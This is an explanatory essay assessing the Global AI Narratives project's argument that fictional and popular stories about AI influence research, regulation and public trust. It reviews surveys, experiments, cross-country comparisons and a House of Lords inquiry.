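# The Global AI Narratives project and its argument that stories about AI shape research, policy and public trust

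## The project and its argument: the 2018 report with the Royal Society

Global AI Narratives (GAIN) is a research project on the stories that people in different parts of the world tell about intelligent machines. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran it from 2018 to 2022. It followed a smaller study, the AI Narratives project of 2017–18, which the Centre carried out with the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. That study covered only the English-speaking West. The researchers behind both projects hold that portrayals of artificial intelligence (AI) influence what scientists work on, how governments regulate the technology and whether the public trusts it.

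The project uses "AI narrative" to mean any portrayal of intelligent machines, fictional or not. Examples include a Terminator film, a newspaper article, an advertisement for a voice assistant and an expert's forecast. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 28-page report published by the Royal Society in November 2018, gives the fullest statement of the project's argument.

### People and money

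Stephen Cave, the Centre's executive director, led the first project with Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Claire Craig, then the Royal Society's chief science policy officer. Kanta Dihal, who also works on literature and science, was the postdoctoral researcher and went on to direct GAIN. Beth Singler, a research fellow in artificial intelligence at Homerton College, Cambridge, took part in both projects. The first project began with questions raised by a series of public discussions on machine learning (the technique by which programs learn from examples) that the Royal Society held in 2016 and 2017.

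The first project had little money of its own. A Leverhulme Trust grant to the Centre funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon, and a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant to another Cambridge institute funded Singler. Cambridge's entry in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, where British universities describe the effects of their research for a national assessment, lists a further £2,013.10 from the Royal Society.

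GAIN was a larger project. The same entry lists £175,000 from DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of the Google-owned AI company, and £174,954.33 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's own record, *Global AI Narratives*, gives the award as $229,960 and its end date as July 2021, while Cambridge's dates for the same grant run to December 2022. The Centre had planned a three-year project with ten workshops outside the United Kingdom and North America. The project closed with a 25-chapter book, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *New book Imagining AI* lists the Leverhulme Trust as a third funder.

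An AI company thus supplied about half of the money in the two main grants for research on how the public sees AI. The conclusion that popular fears are exaggerated would suit such a company, but DeepMind's grant began in December 2018, after the team had finished the report. Industry had a modest presence in the first project. Two speakers at the third workshop held posts at Amazon and DeepMind alongside university chairs, and one of the report's four peer reviewers was chief scientist at Uber.

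### What the team found in the stories

The report draws on four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, historians, literary scholars, journalists, civil servants and people from business. The workshops covered, in turn, the history of stories about intelligent machines, the lessons of earlier technologies, the gap between myth and reality, and the choices that communicators face. The report records expert discussion and, as the team stated, is not a systematic review of the literature. It can be very informative about what specialists think, but it is weaker evidence of how common a type of story is or how it affects an audience.

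The team also began with a diagnosis of what was wrong with stories about AI. By its own account, it started the project because it perceived a gap between the stories and the science, a prevalence of fear and a lack of diversity. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), published eleven months before the report, already criticises dominant stories for dwelling on human-like AI. The workshops elaborated this diagnosis and were not designed to overturn it.

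Three features of AI stories stand out in the report, and the first is the humanoid body. The team reasoned that people imagine AI in human form because they take themselves as the model of an intelligent being and picture machines doing human work. Film and television also need actors to play the machines. Humanoid machines usually have a gender, often an exaggerated one, as with the muscular Terminator or the beautiful robot Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014). E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels are exceptions to the humanoid pattern, with AI that is spread across a whole society.

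Popular portrayals also tend towards extremes, in which AI either ends disease and war or makes people obsolete or destroys them (Cave and Dihal later catalogued these hopes and fears). The dark version with the longest history is the uprising narrative, in which intelligent machines turn on their makers. The team traced it from *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature is biological, through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", to the Terminator films. The explanation is partly commercial. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world offers none. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble past successes, and British news editors under time pressure turn to pictures of the Terminator.

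Finally, the team found little diversity among the writers and characters of the best-known stories. Stock images of AI tend to show white plastic robots with Caucasian features, which the team believes continues an old association of whiteness with intellect.

These observations are probably right, and most readers will find them familiar, but the team gave no count of films, novels or articles. The only quantitative result on the content of stories came from an analyst who studied a collection of film subtitles and found that control, and the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. That result does not show how often AI has a human body on screen or how often the story ends in catastrophe.

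### From stories to policy

The causal argument starts from the premise that most people know little about how AI works, so they base their expectations on the applications they have used and on common stories about the future. According to the Royal Society report, many of those stories concern either a very small part of current research or machines that are "decades if not centuries away". The public therefore develops what the team called false expectations and false fears, which do not match what the technology can do.

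False expectations feed hype, and developers and communicators may add to it by promising too much. Research money flows to whatever is prominent in the stories, at the expense of other fields. When the technology fails to deliver, the hype collapses and the public loses confidence in the technology and its promoters. Meanwhile, governments may have left the sector alone, believing it needed no help or supervision. It may then grow too slowly, or quickly in directions that conflict with social values.

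False fears may lead legislators to regulate so heavily that they stifle innovation, or to spend time on rules for something that will never need them. They may also lead people to turn down technology that would have helped them. And a debate about humanoid robots can crowd out less dramatic problems that already exist, such as biased decisions by machine-learning systems, threats to privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. This last point is an early version of the distraction claim, which later became central to the dispute over existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future).

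The team saw two ways in which stories about AI influence the policymakers who set rules and budgets. Politicians either absorb the stories themselves, like anyone else, or respond to them because they resonate with the public. Members of the team put their case to a House of Lords inquiry while the project was still under way.

This argument is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence. That means showing that stories change beliefs, that the new beliefs last, and that they alter a law or a research budget. The team was mostly careful, and qualified nearly every step in the report with "can", "may" or "could". Later descriptions make stronger claims. According to the summary of GAIN on the Templeton World Charity Foundation's site, for example, public perceptions "will largely determine" how AI develops, but the summary gives no supporting evidence.

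Another difficulty is that the argument is compatible with too much regulation or too little, and with a sector that grows too slowly or too fast. Since almost any outcome would fit, the outcome alone cannot confirm the argument. The word "false" is also a problem, because whether a fear is false depends on what AI will be able to do and when, and the team relied on its own 2018 judgement for that forecast.

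Some of the report's own material suggests a less impressionable public. In the dialogues on AI that the team summarised, people judged each application separately, asking what it was for, why it was necessary and who would benefit. They may well have seen the Terminator films, but they could evidently judge a medical or policing system on its merits.

### Three earlier technologies

The team looked to nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change for evidence that stories can influence what happens to a technology. At the second workshop, scientists and others who had played a leading part in those debates described how they unfolded. The report condenses their accounts into one page on each topic.

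Nuclear power is an example of hype followed by disappointment. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The participants recalled that this kind of excitement created hopes of rapid progress that the industry could not meet, which affected public and private investment. Meanwhile, fear of the mushroom cloud and the invisible danger of radiation influenced regulation.

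The Strauss episode supports only part of this. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined it in the commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Strauss said he was speaking for himself. The power industry distanced itself from the idea. The head of a Cleveland utility dismissed it as "a myth", and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". If the people who had to buy reactors did not believe the slogan, it is a poor example of hype influencing their investment. But it did damage the industry's reputation. As late as 2003, the chairman of its trade association complained that the phrase had plagued nuclear power since the early days. The effect of frightening stories on regulation is also hard to separate from the effect of the real accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

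The participants described how GM crops became a focus for wider concerns about globalisation, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism. Supporters spoke of vitamin-enriched rice and drought-tolerant plants, while opponents asked who owned the seeds and who would profit. The team saw a parallel with AI, where a few corporations also dominate.

This case fits badly with the first link of the causal argument. An EU-funded study of attitudes to GM crops, based on focus groups in five countries, tested the common belief that people oppose the crops because they don't know the science. *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (Times Higher Education, 2002) reports that the researchers found no evidence that a mixture of ignorance and a desire for zero risk explains public resistance. The full study, hosted by Lancaster University, puts the ignorance of lay people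 first in a list of "myths" that officials and other interested parties held about the public. If AI is similar, better information about the technology will not remove the objections, because many of them concern the institutions in charge of it.

In *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana*, researchers agree that ignorance does not drive scepticism, but they say the media play a key role in encouraging people to see GM food as risky. On this view, stories can sway well-informed people too, so their influence would not depend on a knowledge gap.

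The climate case is mainly about communication. Words such as "unlikely" and "low confidence" mean different things to scientists and the public. Distant consequences leave people feeling powerless or indifferent, and whether they see climate change as a technological or an environmental problem affects which solutions they favour. These lessons are useful for explaining AI, but they have little to do with false fears or bad regulation.

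Unlike the other two cases, climate change has been studied through experiments with fiction. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned readers to stories about climate change or to an unrelated short story. According to one of the researchers, writing in Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, the climate stories made readers more worried and raised the priority they gave to the issue, by small to medium amounts. A month later the differences were no longer statistically significant. So fiction can change beliefs, at least briefly. But one short story is far less exposure than decades of stories about killer robots, and the experiment does not show what repeated exposure does.

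The three analogies make it credible that public argument about a technology affects its reception, but they do not establish that stories caused the policies that followed. As the team acknowledged, the accounts are recollections by people who took part in the disputes. They also deal with official promises, press coverage and scientific language rather than fiction, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a film can change a law. The team did not compare these cases with a technology that attracted lurid stories but light regulation, or dull stories but strict rules. AI's own past would have been a closer parallel. The team mentioned that earlier waves of hype and disillusionment had real effects on AI research, but did not develop the example.

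Dillon and Craig, who co-wrote the 2018 report, were more cautious in *Storylistening* (2022). They discuss the Terminator picture that often accompanies news about AI, and they count the belief that it "will distort public reasoning" among the "unexamined conclusions" people draw from it. The 2018 report had suggested something close to that belief. They now recommend asking how a particular story functions before assuming that it does harm. As an example of fiction reaching policy, they cite Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), which, together with quantitative models of nuclear war, informed US policy in the 1960s.

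### Remedies and missing evidence

The report contains qualifications that summaries tend to omit. Some participants thought that extreme fear had benefited nuclear power by pushing engineers to build safety into their working culture early on. Stories also inspire people to enter the field and let a society debate possible futures in advance. Researchers can even use the Terminator to open a talk and then explain why it is implausible. The team concluded that controlling public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable".

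The remedies are correspondingly mild, and many are questions for journalists, scientists and artists. The team suggested that communicators convey how uncertain forecasts are and interest people without adding to the hype. Writers could model intelligence on something other than the human body, such as ant colonies or businesses, or set their stories among the mundane uses of AI. The team wanted a wider range of people to be heard, and pointed to existing networks such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. It also favoured more public dialogue, with training for scientists and money for public engagement within large research grants. If the GM findings carry over to AI, dialogue is the most promising of these remedies, because it lets people ask who benefits, which more accurate stories would not answer.

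In a separate box, the team listed the research it still lacked, including a comparison between regions, which GAIN was to supply. The team also wanted detailed studies of individual scientists and a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers' careers and choice of problems, since it had only interviews and other qualitative work to go on. Dillon has since taken up part of this work with a fellowship on the direct influence of literature on mid-twentieth-century AI researchers, described in the University of Cambridge's *Sarah Dillon awarded Leverhulme Research Fellowship*. The list also included research into who profits from the prevalent stories and a closer link with work on AI ethics.

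The proposal closest to testing the causal argument was a study of ten years of media coverage, which would track the relationship between coverage, public perception and policy in several countries. In 2018, the research on press coverage that the team could cite dealt with a single newspaper, the *New York Times*.

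## Public trust: the catalogue of hopes and fears, the British survey and comparisons between countries

In the 2018 report, the team described popular stories about AI as extreme and supported this with examples and expert discussion. Cave and Dihal then sorted the stories more systematically and, with Kate Coughlan of the BBC, surveyed the British public about them.

### Four hopes and four fears

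Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and grouped their visions of AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. AI might let people live much longer ("immortality"), but they may lose their identity ("inhumanity"). It might free them from work ("ease") or make them redundant ("obsolescence"). It might satisfy their desires, including the desire for company ("gratification"), until they no longer need one another ("alienation"). It might give them power over others ("dominance") or turn against them ("uprising").

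Control links each hope to its fear. A state might want AI to defend it, as in the Terminator films, where the enemy Skynet began as a defence network. A weapon that waits for a human order at every step is slow, so its builders make it intelligent and let it act alone. While it does what they want, it gives them power over their enemies. But because it can act alone, it can also use that power against its builders if they lose control of it. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, traced this tension to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". They found the hopeful half of the story as early as the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help in his forge.

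Control explains the other pairs less well. A machine companion may cause alienation by drawing its owner away from other people, even while obeying the owner perfectly. Any loss of control in this case is over the owner's own habits rather than the machine.

The four pairs are also only one way to divide the material. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and writers on 115 fictional AI systems and described them using nine elements. Cave and Dihal's scheme is simple enough to put to the public, and other researchers have reused it. But it covers mainly the English-speaking West, and it doesn't show which themes audiences believe.

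### Fiction as drama and metaphor

Isabella Hermann, a researcher then at the Technical University Berlin, objected to the way the catalogue treats fiction, briefly in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) and at length in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021). She argues that screenwriters give AI a will, feelings and often a body, whatever real machines can do, because a drama needs characters who want something and a film needs actors to play them. In her view, viewers learn little about technology from the result. She reads *Ex Machina* as a film about sexism and male ego in the tech world, and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) as a Pinocchio story about a child's fear of abandonment. She argues that people who take such films as forecasts will worry about machines with minds of their own and overlook the companies and governments that use AI to score and monitor them.

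Hermann disagrees most sharply with a standard that Cave and Dihal proposed, that stories about intelligent machines should "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". She accepts it for science communication but not for fiction. She then applies it to *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary by Beth Singler that the Centre itself helped to make. The film includes a fictional strand in which a child actor plays an AI trying to get out of a research facility. Hermann could see a reason for an actress to play the robot in *Ex Machina*, but none for a child to play the AI in a film meant to inform.

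The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan shares Hermann's dislike of literal readings, which she criticised in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023). In her chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she argues that in *R.U.R.* and James Cameron's Terminator films, humans who have become like machines destroy the world. When journalists write that killer robots have jumped from the pages of science fiction, they leave out that warning and draw attention away from the arms trade.

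Cave and Dihal do not seem to have replied in print, but they could reasonably answer that Hermann explains what the films mean, whereas the project's argument depends on what viewers take from them. A viewer can miss the metaphor and still remember the killer robot. Hermann worries about this too, so both sides agree that literal readings distort people's picture of AI. Her objection weakens the call for more realistic fiction, but only audience research can show how many viewers take the films literally.

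### The "Scary Robots" survey

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) put the eight hopes and fears to 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. The respondents belonged to an online panel that the market research agency GfK ran for the BBC, and the team weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents read a one-sentence statement of each hope or fear and said whether they had heard it in the media or in conversation, then rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results may not reflect current opinion.

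| Narrative | Statement, in brief | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine could let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
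| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI to human interaction | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The percentages for excitement and likelihood count scores of 8 to 10, and those for concern count scores of 1 to 3.

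Respondents were more worried than excited. Only ease and immortality excited more people than they concerned, and a perfect AI friend, which the team had written as a hope, worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. Asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 7.7% of respondents expressed anxiety instead of explaining it, some with a single word such as "creepy". But Cave and colleagues overstated the result when they concluded that, in certain countries, most of the public finds drawbacks even in the hopeful visions, because no hopeful statement concerned more than 34% of respondents.

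The wording of the survey statements also affects how the results can be read. The uprising statement was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It did not refer to machines turning on their makers, so a person could agree with it while thinking of chess or data processing. The 30% who thought it likely were therefore not necessarily predicting a revolt, and only about a fifth of respondents expected it to affect them in their lifetime. The obsolescence statement covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation, as the team acknowledged.

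The survey's main weakness as evidence for the project's argument is that it did not measure exposure to fiction. Respondents who had heard an idea could have come across it in a film, a newspaper or a conversation. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues said that this sample was too small to support valid conclusions. Dihal was less careful in the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, where she said that the survey had revealed that *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot* were the films that "influenced most people". Respondents mentioned those three titles nine times in total and were not asked what had influenced them.

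The low count does not prove that films have no influence either, because people often forget where they picked up an idea. The count also depends on the question. In a German survey described in Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, researchers asked which AI machines people knew from films, books or comics, and 76% cited the Terminator. So a character can be familiar and still not come to mind when someone explains what AI is.

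Two further results are hard to explain by media influence alone. People from poorer and less educated households were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea than better-off respondents (38.7% against 47.1%). The team had expected them to know it well, because British tabloids illustrate even mild AI news with pictures of the Terminator. And 61.8% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, regardless of which of the eight ideas they had heard. Their reasons were mostly about institutions. They said that companies would go ahead regardless and that politicians did not listen, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Some older people said AI was being developed for the young. More accurate stories about AI would do little to address these concerns.

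More recent British data suggest the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* presents a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents about eight specific uses of AI. It found that 40% had used a large language model such as ChatGPT. Concern about AI in welfare assessments had risen from 44% to 59% in two years, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. On police facial recognition, 54% worried about false accusations. Fears of killer robots had evidently not displaced ordinary worries about errors and fairness. The survey gives more support to the 2018 team's fear that less dramatic systems go unnoticed, since 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits.

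### Experiments on cause and effect

Surveys like these can show that a belief is common, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a story produced it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran such an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Opponents of a ban on these weapons had accused campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

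Young and Carpenter described their survey on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which Hollywood films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first.

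The result for these fans is the best evidence here that fiction affects opinion, but they chose science fiction themselves and may differ from other people in other ways. The order of the questions was random, which makes it more credible that a reminder of the films strengthened the fans' opposition. The list of titles had no effect on everyone else. That counts against the idea that a passing reference to the Terminator sways the public, but it is a weak test of the project's claim about decades of exposure, because most Americans already know about killer robots from films and the experiment had no group unfamiliar with the idea.

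Carpenter has argued that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening, and that campaigners channel this fear rather than create it. But another researcher, replying to her in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), reported that public support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. Security arguments can apparently change opinion even though a frightening name does not.

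A larger and more recent experiment supports this distinction between content and style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like descriptions mislead readers, a concern close to the 2018 team's complaint about humanoid AI. They analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited online. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. Models "think" and "make decisions" in one version, and the researchers replaced such wording in the other while keeping the substance. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

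The wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned whether AI will match human teachers. A further 97 people read published articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and afterwards they viewed its effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A larger factor is stronger evidence that opinions changed, but it does not measure how much they changed.

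The warning texts had no comparison group of their own, and the questions on safety testing differed before and after reading, so some of the change in answers on safety testing may come from the questions. The result on society is easier to interpret because the question was the same both times. The evidence on loss of control, the belief nearest to the uprising narrative, was inconclusive. Participants also read factual articles, only once, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Any change may well fade within a month, as it did in the climate fiction experiment described earlier.

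Factors other than stories also influence opinion. In a large survey of American adults, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that concern about AI varied with experience of chatbots, trust in science, gender and whether people favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. These are correlations too, but they offer an alternative explanation of why some people worry more than others. Direct experience is especially important because few people had any in 2018, and people who use chatbots every day have less need of films to learn what AI is like. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) suggests that direct experience has probably changed how much public discourse influences perceptions.

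### Japan, India and the rest of the world

GAIN extended the argument to other cultures. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, differences in religion, language, philosophy, literature and film had led to different ideas of what intelligent machines can and should be. The workshops brought together local scholars, artists and AI researchers to present their own traditions. One was held in Tokyo with Waseda University on 12 September 2018, and its notice says the project would explore how narrative traditions "have shaped both popular hopes and fears for AI". The influence of stories was thus a premise of the research. Experts at a workshop could describe the stories but not measure their effect. Cave and Dihal's book *Imagining AI* (2023) came out of this work.

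Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that the greatest difference she had found was in Japan, where twentieth-century stories were much more positive about AI. Doraemon, a cuddly blue cat from the future, has inspired a great many people, and the previous generation had Astro Boy, a friendly robot hero whom Dihal called "very much the opposite of the Terminator". Asked whether such stories affect how societies respond to AI, she said "Yes, absolutely", and pointed to Japan's interest in care robots.

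Friendly robots in childhood cartoons may well make a care robot more welcome. But in the same answer, Dihal gave another reason, that Japan's ageing population needs care. She contrasted Japan with India, where people worry more about losing jobs to technology. Either reason could explain a warmer reception for robots in Japan, so the comparison can't show which one is responsible. There is also little evidence for the British side of the comparison, since only two respondents to the "Scary Robots" survey named *The Terminator*.

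India is a harder case for the theory. In another chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan adapted four of Cave and Dihal's categories to military AI and asked 510 people in India about them in an English-language online survey in January 2023. Asked for Indian stories that the four categories missed, respondents most often named the films *Robot* (2010), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One* (2011). In *Robot*, a scientist builds an android, Chitti, to replace Indian soldiers. After a rival installs a malicious chip, Chitti kills the rival, makes an army of copies of itself and fights government troops. In *Ra.One*, a video game villain enters the real world to kill the player who challenged him. The villain's name echoes that of Ravana, the demon king of the *Ramayana*. A few respondents mentioned the *Mahabharata*, presumably thinking of its divine weapons,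 such as Krishna's discus, which finds its target and returns.

India has its own very popular uprising stories, and Hollywood's are also seen there. Yet it was the country most favourable to autonomous weapons in two international surveys by the polling company Ipsos that Bode and Mohan cite, with support at 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. Bode and Mohan suggest that border disputes with neighbouring countries may help to explain this. The films may also contribute, since in *2.0* Chitti returns to fight on the government's side. When asked which kind of story had influenced them most, 35% of respondents chose dominance, the hopeful story about better weapons, and 25% chose uprising.

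Bode and Mohan also asked people directly about popular culture's influence on them, which the British survey had not done. Some 57% said it had affected their views on whether to regulate military AI. When asked to explain how, half said they did not know, and another 15% gave invalid answers, such as text copied from the internet. Bode and Mohan rightly treat their findings on influence as inconclusive, since people can easily agree that films have affected them without being able to name any effect.

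In Ipsos's yearly international polls, people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This confirms that attitudes differ, which was a large part of GAIN's case for studying AI outside the West, but it does not show that stories cause the difference. Doraemon, for example, cannot explain enthusiasm across both Asia and Latin America. These regions also differ in income, age, job markets, trust in government and experience of AI, and people in some countries may be more willing to give a pollster a positive answer.

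Public opinion could also shape the stories. Studios and publishers want to sell, so a public that already likes machines will get stories with friendlier robots. A country's history could also affect both its fiction and its people's opinions, for instance if industrial growth made them hopeful about technology. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show the same stories to randomly chosen people in several countries and question them again months later.

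## Policy and research: the House of Lords inquiry and the influence of stories on AI developers

Stories could also influence AI without changing public opinion, by reaching lawmakers or developers directly. The project's best-documented contact with lawmakers was with the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the British Parliament's upper chamber. The committee began an inquiry in the summer of 2017.

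### The Lords committee

Dillon, Dihal and other members of the team gave the committee an oral presentation in 2017, probably during its visit to Cambridge on 16 November. Cambridge's entry in REF 2021 lists a letter from the chair, Lord Clement-Jones, dated 21 November. He called the team's input "revelatory" and said that the committee "had not considered the impact of fictional narratives" on public perception in this way before. The Centre sent written evidence in December, according to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

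The House of Lords committee devoted a chapter of its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, to public understanding of AI. The committee described the AI of popular culture as "light-years away" from a more complex and mundane reality, and thought a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Most people had heard of some uses of machine learning, but only 9% of those surveyed for the Royal Society in 2017 knew the term.

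Many AI researchers told the committee that the public had an unduly negative view of AI, and they blamed Hollywood and inaccurate press reports. They also complained that people worried about remote threats such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and overlooked immediate ones. Some feared a backlash like the one against GM crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said journalists have an incentive to put robots or AI in a headline because the article then gets twice as many clicks.

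Other witnesses blamed the AI community itself. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists often exaggerated AI's potential in order to win prestigious grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why researchers were not working with the media to get the right stories published.

Witnesses also disagreed about what public engagement was for. Many researchers wanted it to build trust in AI, while others replied that some applications would not deserve trust. The historian David Edgerton warned Parliament and the government against trying to make people embrace changes "dictated from above". The committee wanted the government to build public confidence in how to use AI and to explain the risks. But it said that public bodies should not intervene directly in how the media report on AI or try to promote "an entirely positive view" of it.

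Much of this resembles the Royal Society report that the team published seven months later, including the humanoid robot, the GM comparison and the complaint about distraction, but the committee cited other sources in its footnotes. It cited the AI researcher Toby Walsh, Will Slocombe, the online grocer Ocado and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics for the complaint about Hollywood, and Baroness Harding, University College London and the Royal Academy of Engineering for the GM comparison. It did cite the Royal Society, but for the finding that people judge AI by who is using it and who benefits. It did not cite the Centre's written evidence in the footnotes to this discussion.

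The committee would therefore probably have written a similar chapter without the team. A good presentation can still change how people read the rest of the evidence, even if the final report doesn't cite it, and the chair's letter, written during the inquiry, suggests that this one made an impression. Cambridge's REF entry goes a little further, stating that the committee's chapter focused on public understanding "following receipt of" the team's evidence, but this establishes only the order of events, not the cause. The university wrote the entry for an assessment that helps determine its public funding, so it had a strong incentive to present the best case.

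The episode is also evidence about the influence of researchers, whereas the project's argument is about the influence of stories. The committee had clearly heard of killer robots, and it concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The project argues that false fears may lead to heavy regulation, but the committee advised against AI-specific regulation at that stage. The warnings about Hollywood may have worked, or the experienced legislators may not have needed them.

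### Other policy contacts and the 2024 debate

Cambridge's most specific claim of influence on government concerns the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. Its chair testified that her engagement with the project had "directly influenced" the creation of a working group on narratives. She was well placed to know, but she had ties to the project. She co-founded CogX, a technology festival to which the project contributed talks and panels every year from 2017 to 2020, and she drew on the team's research in her own book. Cambridge did not identify any decision that resulted from the working group.

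The other contacts in the REF 2021 entry are further from lawmaking. The 2019 World Government Summit in Dubai included a sub-committee on under-represented AI narratives, and Dillon chaired its expert group. She and Olivia Belton ran a storytelling session at a UNESCO forum in Paris. Boeing paid about £92,000 for their study of how people see autonomous flight, in which focus groups played a collaborative storytelling game. The main themes were technical failure, trustworthiness and anxiety about the climate. These practical worries resemble those in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, even though participants were invited to make up stories.

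The Conservative peer Lord Ranger made the same complaint about Hollywood in March 2024, when the Lords debated a bill to create an AI regulator. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had sat on the 2017–18 committee, had introduced the bill. Lynch (2024), in *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear*, reported that Lord Ranger said films had planted "seeds of fear and fascination". He named Skynet and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He supported the bill's aims but doubted that a single authority could regulate AI, and he wanted to leave developers room to innovate.

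His speech suggests that the idea remains familiar, but it is weak evidence of the project's influence, since other witnesses were already making the same complaint in 2017. Politicians also have other reasons to worry about advanced AI. In January 2026, the government told peers that some experts believed artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The project counts expert forecasts as AI narratives, so by its definition a minister who listens to a forecaster is influenced by a narrative. This makes the claim that narratives influence policymakers easier to confirm but less interesting, because the original worry was that policymakers would treat films as forecasts.

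### What AI researchers read

Lord Ranger also said that films had inspired engineers who went on to found the biggest technology companies. The project makes a similar claim about researchers. In the University of Cambridge feature, Singler said that young white men write most AI stories, with readers like themselves in mind, and that this "directly influences AI researchers" and their work. At the time, the team was still studying what researchers read and whether it affected their work.

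For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, communication with others, ethical thinking and ideas about future societies.

Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, reported that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on one interviewee's wish to work in cognitive robotics. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a "cooler interface", though it had not given them their research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of how people behave. At one major AI centre, two communal areas are named after Asimov and Iain M.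 Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she ought to read them. Dillon worried that this shared taste could shut out people who do not know the books, most of which seem to be by white British and American men.

In these examples, stories affect how researchers enter the field, talk to one another and think about their work more than they affect what researchers build. Dillon wrote that claims of direct influence are "very rare" and often turn out to be false or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he is famous for inventing it in fiction. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months working, without success, on a way of hauling things into space.

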